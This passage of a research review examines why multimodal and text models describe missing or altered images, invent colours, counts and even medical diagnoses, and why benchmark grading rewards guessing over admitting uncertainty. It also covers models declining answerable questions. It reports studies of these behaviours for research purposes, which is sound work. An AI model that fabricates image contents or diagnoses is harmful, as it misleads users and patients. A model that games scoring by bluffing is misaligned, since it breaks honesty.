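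The models made the reverse mistake on questions such as "What color are most strawberries?", where the right answer was red whatever the photograph showed. They answered 84–87% of these questions correctly with the original photographs but only 38–47% with the recoloured ones, because they often gave the colour in the photograph. The researchers also converted one model's intermediate calculations into word probabilities, layer by layer. For the questions about "most" objects, the usual colour became more probable in the middle and later layers, and then the colour in the photograph often overtook it.

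The two studies probably disagree because their tasks differ. The choice of models doesn't explain it, since Qwen2-VL-7B got 84% of the recoloured objects right, while its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 17% in the study by Vo and colleagues. A blue strawberry is blue nearly all over, and Golovanevsky and colleagues chose new colours that were easy to tell from the old ones. An extra leg takes up a small part of an otherwise ordinary picture of a puma, and a model has to find and count every leg to notice it. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their images, accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. This fits the explanation, although most of the errors remained.

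Counting is difficult for these models in any case, so Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, kept most of the numbers small and checked the images with people, who got 97.5% of the altered ones right. The 16 models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 49.5% on altered ones. On the altered images, 77% of the errors were the usual count. The models gave the usual count much more often when the researchers had removed a part (64–67%) than when they had added one (22–36%), so they evidently fill in a missing part from memory more easily than they overlook an extra one.

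Tests with altered images have given mixed results on whether larger models give the usual answer more often. Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions of two open-weight models did so more often than the smaller versions (72% against 59% for Pixtral, and 68% against 53% for Qwen2.5-VL). Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger versions gave the usual answer less often in every open-weight family they compared except Gemma-3. Whether size affects how likely a model is to report that a picture is missing is a separate question.

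*When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of these experiments to testing a missing colour. It showed models black-and-white outlines of objects with strong colour associations and asked, for example, "What color is the apple in the image?" GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B named a colour for 15–25% of the uncoloured drawings. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and neither did the human participants, whose options included white.

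The researchers also coloured in increasing amounts of each drawing. Once an object's usual colour covered 20% of it, every model gave that colour more often than not, while about 70% of people's answers were still "white". In one case, GPT-5-mini had set a threshold of 50% and described the apple as mostly white, but still answered "red". With plain shapes, which have no usual colour, the models invented nothing and gave answers similar to people's, so their errors with the drawings came from what they had learned about the objects, not from a general habit of naming colours.

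### Fixed, conventional and arbitrary colours

The colour of the Central line is fixed, so texts about the current map ought to agree on it. Reporting bias should also be mild, because passengers use the colour to find the line, which gives writers a reason to mention it.

Texas is red only by convention, and a great deal of text since 2000 repeats the phrase "red state". Far less text is likely to describe the colours on NBC's 1988 map. If that map is missing from a passage about the 1988 election, the date should weaken the model's expectation of red, but the model may still answer "red" because the phrase is so common. This differs from the banana, whose usual colour writers leave out.

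France has no usual map colour for a model to learn. A model might still favour blue, since texts about France often mention its blue-shirted football team, *Les Bleus*, and a flag with a blue stripe, though neither is related to maps. No study here tested this, but models can fall back on a default when they have little to go on. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared people's choices with those of 162 models that match text to images. The models reproduced human colour associations for foods and plants, but chose the same blue for some abstract words. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026), two Qwen models kept answering "warm" when choosing among four labels for an image's colour bias, and so scored no better than chance. The researchers suspect this happened because of how often warm-colour words appear in text, but they didn't test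 it. A larger Qwen model and the leading commercial ones scored at least 92%.

The plain shapes in the drawings were visibly white, so the models had a correct colour to give. With a missing map, there is no visible colour to report, so the results with shapes don't show that a model would be less inclined to invent a colour for France than for the Central line.

A better prior wouldn't solve the problem either. In the study by Paik and colleagues, the models' probabilities came closest to the human ratings for things like cars and shirts, because both the probabilities and the ratings were spread over many colours. But a model can't work out the colour of a particular car from how common each colour is among cars, or the colour of France on a missing map from how common each colour is for France on other maps.

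## Why does training lead a model to fill the gap?

A model that has learned how often maps show France in blue could still report that the map is missing instead of naming a colour. It often doesn't, partly because of how developers train and grade models. During training, vision-language models can ignore some images with little penalty, and they get little or no practice with missing ones. Developers also grade models of every kind mostly with tests that give full marks for a lucky guess and none for an honest "I don't know".

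### What a model loses by ignoring the image

When a vision-language model trains on a question about an image, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 0 if the model gives the right answer a probability of 1, and 1 bit if it gives a probability of one half.

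Ahmed and colleagues calculated how much higher the loss would be for a model that never used its images. Their Proposition 1 compares the best possible model with the best possible model that ignores images:

L(blind) − L(best) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

L is the average loss. Q, V and A stand for the question, the image and the answer, and the vertical bar means "given". H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who has only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once they also see the image. The difference, I(A; V | Q), is how much information the image adds about the answer for someone who already has the question. The result follows because a model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true frequencies, and at that point the loss equals the entropy.

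Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training set contains 100 questions about the colour of the Central line, each with a Tube map. The line is red on 95 of the maps and black on the other five, which are black-and-white. A model that uses the maps can give the correct colour a probability of 100% every time, so its loss is 0. A model that ignores them does best by giving red a probability of 95% and black 5%. Its loss is 0.074 bits on each red map and 4.32 bits on each black-and-white one, which averages 0.29 bits. The image therefore adds 0.29 bits of information per question.

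Now suppose the questions are about the colour of France, which is blue on 40% of the maps, green on 25%, pink on 20% and some other colour on 15%. Treating "other" as a single answer, a model that ignored the maps would lose 1.90 bits per question, more than six times as much. Training therefore favours using the map much more strongly for France than for the Central line.

Even in the Tube example, the model that uses the image has the lower loss, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that Proposition 1 does not show whether training will find that model or one that ignores the image. They suspect that training favours ignoring the image because the language part of the model has already trained on huge amounts of text. It can immediately answer many questions from their wording, which leaves little error for the image-processing part to learn from. Asadi and colleagues similarly hypothesise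 that models take the shortest route to the correct answer and rely on what they have already learned, and they call for controlled training experiments to test this.

The value of an image varies widely across the benchmarks that Ahmed and colleagues used. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, the five models they tested averaged 41% without the images and 43% with them. On DocVQA's scanned documents, the images added 77 points. (The researchers caution that these gains in accuracy are not estimates of I(A; V | Q).) The benchmarks appear to support the theory that models invent answers because they lose so little by ignoring images, but that is mostly an effect of question format. If the theory is right, models should answer without the image most often where images add least. Across the ten benchmarks they did, with a correlation of −0.87, but the benchmarks where images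 added least were mostly multiple-choice, a format that encourages models to answer. The correlation was only −0.07 among multiple-choice questions and −0.05 among open questions.

Ignoring images can't be the whole explanation, because a model can use images well and still invent their contents. On DocVQA, the same models that read the documents accurately gave a substantive answer to 39% of the questions when the document was missing.

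### Inputs that training never contains

In the usual training data, every question comes with the image it is about. The loss therefore depends only on how the model responds when the image is present. Two models that respond identically in those cases have the same loss, even if one reports that a map is missing and the other invents a description of it. This is the first part of Proposition 2, and it follows directly from the definition of the loss.

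The model still has to produce some reply when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it answers as if it had averaged over the pictures that the question makes likely:

p(a | q, no image) = sum over all pictures v of p(a | q, v) × p̂(v | q)

Here p(a | q, v) is the probability of answer a when the model sees picture v, and p̂(v | q) is how likely the model takes picture v to be, given only the question. (The original uses an integral instead of a sum.)

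Suppose a reader asks what colour France is on a missing map. With the invented shares for France, maps where it is blue give the answer "blue" a probability of 40%, maps where it is green give "green" 25%, and so on. None of these maps adds to the probability of "the map is missing", because that was never the right answer when there was a map. If the model writes the most likely answer, it says without hedging that France is blue, and it is wrong 60% of the time. If it chose a colour at random in the same proportions, it would be wrong more than 71% of the time.

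Ahmed and colleagues then replace the average with the answer for the single most likely picture. This is accurate when one picture is much more likely than the rest, or when all the likely pictures agree, as they nearly do for the Central line. For France, the difference is large. A model that averaged over the possible maps would give blue a probability of 40%, whereas a model that used only one imagined map with a blue France would give it almost 100%. Both would write "France is blue", though only the first model's probabilities would reflect the uncertainty about the colour.

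Ahmed and colleagues assume the averaging in their proof. They prove that the loss does not constrain how a model replies when an image is missing. That result would be equally compatible with a model that always declined to answer.

In one of their experiments, they gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B further training of the ordinary kind, using only questions with their proper images. Its accuracy on proper images rose from 49% to 56%, but its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%, and on blank images alone it reached 100%. Every reply in the training data was an answer, and the model apparently learned to answer whatever it was shown. Some of the rise may be due to the shortness of those answers, typically a single token, since telling the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate nearly as much. Training that also included bad images, with refusals as the correct replies,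 lowered the mirage rate.

The original model's 45% also suggests that the premise is too strict for models people use. A model with no relevant practice would have had to start declining some questions without being trained to. Developers may include some unanswerable questions in post-training, and some are publicly available in VizWiz, a collection of visual questions. Developers generally don't disclose how much of this material went into the leading commercial models.

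### The lean towards disease

If a model fills the gap with likely pictures, its inventions should resemble the pictures in its training data. Ahmed and colleagues add that people tend to publish images that show something noteworthy. A collection of medical images would then contain more disease than a doctor sees in an ordinary week, and a model's inventions would too.

Asadi and colleagues had already asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and give a final diagnosis for five kinds of medical image: a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart trace (ECG), a pathology slide and a photograph of a skin mole. The prompt said that there was one attachment, but there was none. They ran each question 200 times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in the model's choice of words.

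The most common results included "normal" and no diagnosis, a category that covered refusals, empty replies and admissions that the image was missing. Diseases as a group were considerably more common than either. They included conditions that need urgent attention, such as melanoma, carcinoma and STEMI, a type of heart attack.

The diagnoses varied, which fits averaging over many pictures better than settling on the single most likely one, since that should have produced much the same diagnosis every time. The lean towards disease also fits the theory, but the prompt is another plausible cause. It asked for a "final diagnosis", which would be an odd request for a healthy heart. People who photograph a mole and ask for a diagnosis are also more worried than average, so a model could reasonably predict more disease in their pictures than in the general population. A proper test would compare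 the invented diagnoses with those attached to similar images in the training data, but Asadi and colleagues did not have Google's training data.

The paper's other examples show how strongly a question can shape the imagined picture. Gemini-2.5-Pro, asked to check a missing retinal photograph for diabetic retinopathy, described small haemorrhages and yellowish deposits typical of that disease. Gemini-3-Pro, asked to look for signs of an acute infarction in a missing brain scan, reported a large stroke. GPT-5 got a more neutral question, whether a missing chest X-ray showed any abnormal findings, and reported that the lungs were clear. These are single replies from different models, so they only illustrate the idea.

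Averaging over pictures doesn't explain when a model declines to answer. In Vohra's test, changing "skin mole" to "skin lesion" made Claude Opus 4.7 stop diagnosing melanoma and decline every time. The new word might change which pictures are likely, but averaging over pictures of skin can't produce a refusal. Something else, most likely post-training, must determine whether the model answers.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

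Students who don't know the answer to an exam question usually guess, because a blank earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models guess for the same reason.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever there is any chance of being right, however small. If wrong answers cost points, the average score for guessing becomes

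p − (1 − p) × penalty

and guessing beats abstaining only if p is greater than penalty ÷ (1 + penalty). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 it should be more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 9, more than 90%.

The table applies this to the three missing maps, using hypothetical probabilities that the model's best guess is right. Abstaining scores 0 in every column.

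| Missing map | Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground, Central line | 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| US election, Texas | 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Europe, France | 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should name a colour on every map. With even a small penalty, it should decline to name a colour for France, but guessing the Central line's colour is still worthwhile at every penalty considered.

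Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has other language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so an invented answer may still outscore "I don't know".

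These scores affect models even when a benchmark plays no direct part in training, because developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and which version to release. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrated the problem in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by giving two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in a benchmark called SimpleQA.

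| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

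The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. All four models made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, by between 3 and 13 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, but it improved every model's score when errors carried a penalty of 1.

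### Objections to the grading argument

The argument shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not that benchmark scores made any particular model guess. Vempala, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The 2026 experiments show how the choice of scoring would change a developer's decisions. They did not train one model under each kind of scoring and compare the results, which would be the direct test. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *why language models hallucinate*, also says that the evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations.

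Even though most benchmarks rewarded guessing when OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, the model declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions. The incentive to guess may make honest models less attractive to build, but developers can evidently resist it when they want to.

Models also guess when guessing lowers their expected score. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt so that each model could work out when to abstain. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question. They were too confident in their answers, and knowing the penalty did not correct that.

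Penalties also oversimplify what users want. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be, and that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves out phrases such as "I would guess". When a picture is missing, a labelled guess is often the most useful reply. A grader who checked only the colour could give full marks to "I can't see the map, but the Central line is normally red". Binary grading is therefore a better explanation for why models don't abstain than for why they don't label their guesses, except in multiple-choice tests, where a model can't add a label.

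Missing pictures also fit the theory awkwardly because, under the theory, whether a reply is an error depends only on the prompt and the reply. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues set aside errors that depend on hidden context, such as which kind of phone a user had in mind. Whether "France is blue" is right depends on a map that is in neither the prompt nor the reply. Benchmarks for vision-language models normally supply their images, so they reward guesses about pictures that are hard to read. The theory can explain a mirage only if the habit of guessing carries over from unclear pictures to missing ones, which is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it.

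### When the model reads only text

Proposition 1 doesn't apply to a text-only model reading a passage with missing figures, because the model has no image to ignore. The training gap in Proposition 2 doesn't apply in the same way either, because such passages are probably common in the model's training data. Whoever wrote them could see the figures, so a sentence that begins "On the map below, France is shown in" continues with a colour, and the loss is lower if the model gave that colour a high probability.

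For such a model, the training loss gives a reason for the averaging that Proposition 2 assumes. The loss on these sentences is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each colour follows the words. If authors describe their maps correctly, those frequencies are the average over the maps they were looking at, such as 40% blue and 25% green. Hardly any author adds "there is no map here", because their readers had the map. A text-only model may therefore get direct practice in describing pictures it can't see, whereas a vision-language model only lacks practice in declining. This is an inference from how the loss works, not a measurement of real training text, and authors' habit of leaving out obvious colours would distort the frequencies.

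The closest experimental case is a 3B text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on chest X-ray questions without the images. It gave convincing explanations, which shows that text alone can teach a model to write as if it had seen the missing pictures. But its training data were exam-style questions, which prompt for an answer more directly than a passing mention of a map on a web page.

Even text without a single error would leave a model prone to invention. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that a model which predicts text well should produce some falsehoods under ideal conditions. The later papers extend this to models that answer questions and have seen examples of "I don't know". The difficulty is with arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. For these, a model that has only learned to predict text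 should have an error rate of at least roughly

share of facts that appear exactly once in training − 2 ÷ number of possible wrong answers

leaving out two terms that are small for a model with a lot of training data and well-matched probabilities. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should be wrong about at least 19% or so of them, because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one and the subtraction hardly matters.

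For colours, by contrast, eleven basic colour words leave ten wrong answers, so the subtraction is 0.2. The same 20% then gives a minimum error rate of zero, which means the theorem doesn't show that a model must make mistakes about the colour of France. The theorem is more informative about the number plate that Gemini-3-Pro invented, because the plate had a great many possible values. It also doesn't cover another problem with a missing map, which is that a phrase like "the map below" doesn't identify the map. Even a model that had memorised the colours of every printed map would have no way to determine which one the passage referred to.

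These limits apply to models that have only been trained to predict text. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is not inevitable after that stage, since a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could similarly teach a text-only model to say when a figure is missing.

The grading argument needs the least adjustment to apply to text-only models. It was developed for text questions, which make up most of the benchmarks examined. A text-only model may therefore learn during text prediction to describe missing pictures, and then get little encouragement to stop. Whether that happens depends on its developers, who can reward it for admitting that a figure is missing even if the public benchmarks don't.

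## Does the model register that the picture is missing?

When a model answers "France is blue" about a missing map, its internal calculations may be the same as if it had the map. Or they may differ, but with too little effect to change the reply. In the second case, a developer could try to make better use of the existing signal.

### Being told to guess

One way to find out is to tell the model that the image is missing and see whether its answers change. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions without their images, using two prompts. The first didn't mention that the image was missing. The second said the image had been removed and asked the model to make its best guess from its own knowledge and give its reason.

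Without the notice, GPT-5.1 got 44% of questions right on MicroVQA, 44% on MedXpertQA-MM and 48% on MMMU-Pro. It scored lower on all three benchmarks with the notice. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the notice in 23, worse in five and equally well in two. If the notice made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

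Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two modes. When told that it is guessing, it reasons conservatively from the obvious clues in the question. When not told, it behaves as though there were an image and describes it, drawing on associations and hidden patterns in the benchmark that deliberate guessing misses. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the scores and did not observe it inside the model.

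A simpler explanation for the difference in scores could be refusals, since each would count as a wrong answer. Both prompts told the model that it must select exactly one option, which should have kept refusals rare, but Asadi and colleagues don't report how many there were. Comparing only the questions that GPT-5.1 answered under both prompts would show whether refusals explain the difference. More cautious wording can't explain it, because only the chosen letter counts towards the score.

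The added text also changed several things at once. Asking for a guess may have led the model to reason less about the question. Asking it to use its knowledge may have made it rely less on clues unrelated to the subject, such as one option being more detailed than the rest. Mentioning a missing image may also have made the prompt less like the public copies of these tests, from which Asadi and colleagues suspect models have learned patterns. In another test, they found that Gemini-3-Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark. Both of GPT-5.1's prompts named the benchmark, so the name can't explain the drop in its score. A better control would mention the missing image without asking for a guess.

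The notice evidently gave GPT-5.1 information it had not been acting on. Even without the notice, its calculations may have contained a sign that the image was missing. Outsiders can't inspect those calculations, but they can inspect open-weight models.

### A blank image leaves a clear trace

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine open-weight vision-language models 1,000 questions each, once with the real image and once with a black one. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer while processing an input. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell whether the image was real or black.

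The probe was at least 99% accurate at its best layer for every model, and from the first layer onwards for eight of the nine. Yet the models invented answers to between 1.1% (Qwen3-VL-32B) and 99.4% (Molmo2-4B) of questions with black images. The models that invented answers therefore still encoded some information about the blank image.

A black rectangle differs from a photograph in nearly every pixel, so it is unsurprising that the activations differ too. The probe shows that the information is available but not that the model uses it, and Hong and Quan don't claim that it does.

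In measurements closer to ordinary use, they checked how much more probable a statement such as "The image is completely black" became when the image really was black. For Pixtral-12B, the statement that gained most became about 23 times as probable per token, on average. But the replies the model wrote were still about 21 times as probable per token as that statement. Pixtral acknowledged the blank image in only two of its 1,000 replies, and it invented answers to 91% of the questions. The statements gained much less for Molmo2-4B, and in 43% of cases the gain fell below the researchers' threshold for saying that the model had registered the blank image.

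Across all 9,000 cases, the models registered the blank image and declined 48% of the time. In another 28%, the blank image made the statements much more probable and clearly changed the model's other probabilities, but the model still answered. Earlier versions of the study put this figure at 76% because they wrongly included many refusals. Two people who read a sample of replies agreed on 25 from this group, of which 20 gave a direct answer with no sign that anything was wrong with the image. Some of the answers may have been reasonable, since a few questions can be answered from general knowledge.

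A black image also differs from no image. A missing image should be at least as easy to detect in the activations, but Hong and Quan did not test this.

Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. *MissingBench-Verified* trained one on Qwen3-VL-8B to separate ordinary photographs from copies with an essential part removed, such as a bicycle without its handlebar. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edited photograph gets a higher score than a randomly chosen original, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. From the second layer on, the probe reached 0.89–0.94, compared with 0.82 for the model's own immediate answer. But the probe may have detected traces of the editing software. Among probes trained on small areas of the image, one that read an area far from the missing part did as well as one that read the right place.

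They also pushed the model's activations towards those typical of edited photographs. The model then correctly reported the part as not visible in 65% of the edited photographs, up from 28%. It also reported 22% of the parts in untouched photographs as not visible, up from 3%. The push made the model more likely to say that something was missing, but only partly better at telling when something was.

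### How a text model decides whether to answer

A text-only model gets no clue as obvious as a black rectangle, because a passage with a missing map looks much like any other passage. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues examined how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters handle text questions that can't be answered.

They measured each model's inclination just before it wrote its first word. At that point, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability. The researchers listed 17 words that typically begin a refusal, including "Unfortunately", "Unclear", "Cannot" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

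margin = score of the best answering first word − score of the best declining first word

Suppose a passage mentions a missing map and a reader asks what colour France is. If "Blue" scores 14.0 and "Unfortunately" scores 12.5 (both numbers are invented), the margin is +1.5, which makes "Blue" about 4.5 times as probable. Predicting an answer when the margin is positive and a refusal when it is negative matched the full reply 97.6% of the time.

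The researchers used three sets of questions. The figures below are averages over the ten models. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one.

| Questions | Why some can't be answered | AUROC | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
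| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage is on the right subject but lacks the answer | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | The researchers who built the set removed a document that the answer depends on | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| All three | – | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

The overall AUROC was 0.811, and it was above 0.5 for every model on every set. The models' calculations therefore contain information about whether a question can be answered, and some of it reaches the first word. But the margins of answerable and unanswerable questions overlap considerably, so the models answered 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B, and declined a similar share of the answerable ones.

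None of these questions involved a missing picture. A passage that discusses France and mentions a map may be more like SQuAD 2.0 than MuSiQue, because in SQuAD 2.0 the subject is present and only the answer is missing. The models answered 39% of those unanswerable questions. They rarely answered the unanswerable questions in MuSiQue, where something has been removed, but they were reluctant to answer MuSiQue questions in general.

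### Early pressure and a late correction

Each layer of these models has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one feed-forward block, which processes the information at each position. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the model calculates the final scores from that total. The researchers could therefore treat the margin as a sum of contributions, some favouring an answer and others a refusal.

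To find out which components matter, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of 72 to 87 candidates per model. Each gate ranges from 0, which switches its component off, to 1, which leaves it fully on. Keeping the models' weights fixed, they trained all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to switch everything off in one run and everything on in another. The gates of components that made no difference moved toward 0 in the first run and toward 1 in the second.

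Nguyen and colleagues call a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed on despite the pressure to switch it off, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed off despite the pressure to switch it on. The two kinds together typically made up about 5% of the model.

When the researchers added up the contributions layer by layer, the total favoured answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even on questions the model correctly declined. On those questions, the total then fell sharply below zero. On questions the model answered when it should have declined, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to change the outcome.

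When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions declined rose from 32% to 42%. Even multiplying the output by 1,000 did not stop the models from answering many unanswerable questions. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting components by ten or more almost eliminated refusals of answerable questions. The researchers conclude that the correction exists but is too weak to stop the models from answering.

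The names of the two groups are less exact than they sound. The procedure switches off a component that favours answering more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. A component that pushes towards an answer on every question can therefore be labelled "abstention-promoting", as the researchers acknowledge in an appendix. Removing the components fits the names only partly:

| Components removed | Decisions that changed from declining to answering | Decisions that changed from answering to declining |
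|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% |

Removing components that promote answers produced far more answers, when it should have produced more refusals. The researchers attribute this to these components carrying much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. Consistent with this, AUROC fell by 0.17 on average without them. The early build-up and late correction are therefore better evidence about the running total than about what any one component does.

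The separate contributions were more informative than their sum. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the selected components' contributions whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin, and it reduced false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that used randomly chosen components from outside the selected group was right only 69% of the time, no better than the margin, so the improvement didn't come merely from the extra training. The gain fell to 6.9 points on two sets of questions that the network had not trained on.

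Some of the errors the network corrects are debatable. In one of the researchers' examples, Ministral 3B was given a passage saying that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats in a Scottish election, and was asked whose key figures returned to parliament. It replied that Labour's did not return. This is true and corrects the question's false assumption, but it counts as an error because the model answered an unanswerable question.

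Some replies about missing maps would be misclassified in a similar way. "The passage doesn't include the map" begins with "The", which the main list counts as the start of an answer. "I can't see the map, but the Central line is normally red" begins with "I" and would count as a refusal, although it gives the colour. When the researchers added words like "The" to the list and checked the ten tokens that followed, the size of the circuit and the effect of removing its commitment-promoting part hardly changed. A study of missing pictures would need at least that check, and a separate category for answers clearly marked as guesses.

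### A false image or a habit of words?

When a vision-language model answers a question about a missing picture, its calculations might contain something like a picture or only associations between words. Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of both in Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct.

They read the activations while the models had the image. They labelled a reply mirage-like if it matched the model's reply without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model declined to answer without it. GPT-4o mini reworded each question four times, and they kept pairs of wordings that shared an image and a meaning but got different labels. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising the topic.

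As a check, they trained a second classifier on the words of the replies alone. If it did as well as the probe, the activations would have added nothing. The table shows the accuracy of each on the paired questions, where guessing would give about 50%. The probes are linear and use the running total at a single layer.

| Benchmark | Ovis, activations | Ovis, words | Qwen, activations | Qwen, words |
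|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| All three | 72.2% | 64.9% | 61.2% | 52.2% |

The probes beat the word classifier every time, but sometimes only slightly, and many of their scores are modest. Another type of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 97%. The labels also came from comparing replies with and without the image, so this probe may largely have detected whether the two replies matched.

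Both models' mirages were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, the set of questions about medical scans. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage, false internal images and answers from text alone. They suggest that detection was easier on VQA-RAD because it produces mostly false images, while the other benchmarks produce a mixture, and one probe has more difficulty detecting both kinds.

To support this, they measured how much the wording of a question helps a model reach the right answer:

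PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

The Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) is positive if the question makes the correct answer more probable than a prompt with no content does. For Ovis, it averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The wording of the VQA-RAD questions did not help the model reach the correct answer, so its answers must have come from something else. GPT-5 mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like replies as needing the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA.

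A false picture may be one source of those answers, but the evidence is indirect. VQA-RAD also covers a single subject and has short free-form and yes-or-no questions, while the other two are multiple-choice, and either difference might make a probe's task easier. If mixing questions that need the image with questions that don't were the problem, training a probe only on the first kind should have helped, but accuracy stayed at 58%. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that people and models may need an image for different things, which is why they developed PHI. They also found no trace of mirages in the part of the model that first processes the image, so any false picture would have to form later, in the language part.

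All of this evidence is correlational, since a probe can find a pattern that accompanies mirages without causing them. To show that a false picture leads to the answer, researchers would have to remove or alter it inside the model and see whether the answer changed. Ahmed and colleagues assumed that a model fills in a likely image. A false picture inside the model would make that description literally true, but a model that relied only on words could give the same replies.

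A model could answer "red" for the Central line just by associating the words. France is a better test because text gives little basis for choosing its colour. If the model had formed a false map, its activations should also contain colours for Spain and Germany, and those colours should match its answers to later questions.

### Can a familiar name switch off a refusal?

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found features in a model's activations that indicated whether the model recognised a name, such as an athlete's, as one it could recall facts about. The study identified them with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features.

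By artificially strengthening these features, Ferrando and colleagues could make a model refuse questions about people or things it knew, or invent facts about unfamiliar ones it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the features in a model trained only to predict text, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training had apparently adapted an existing recognition mechanism to control refusals.

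*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Anthropic found that the model refuses by default and that "known entity" features suppress the refusal. On this account, a model invents an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the requested fact.

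A model can recognize a subject and still get facts about it wrong. The forum post describes experiments in which Gemma 2 2B, working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, even though its recognition features worked as usual.

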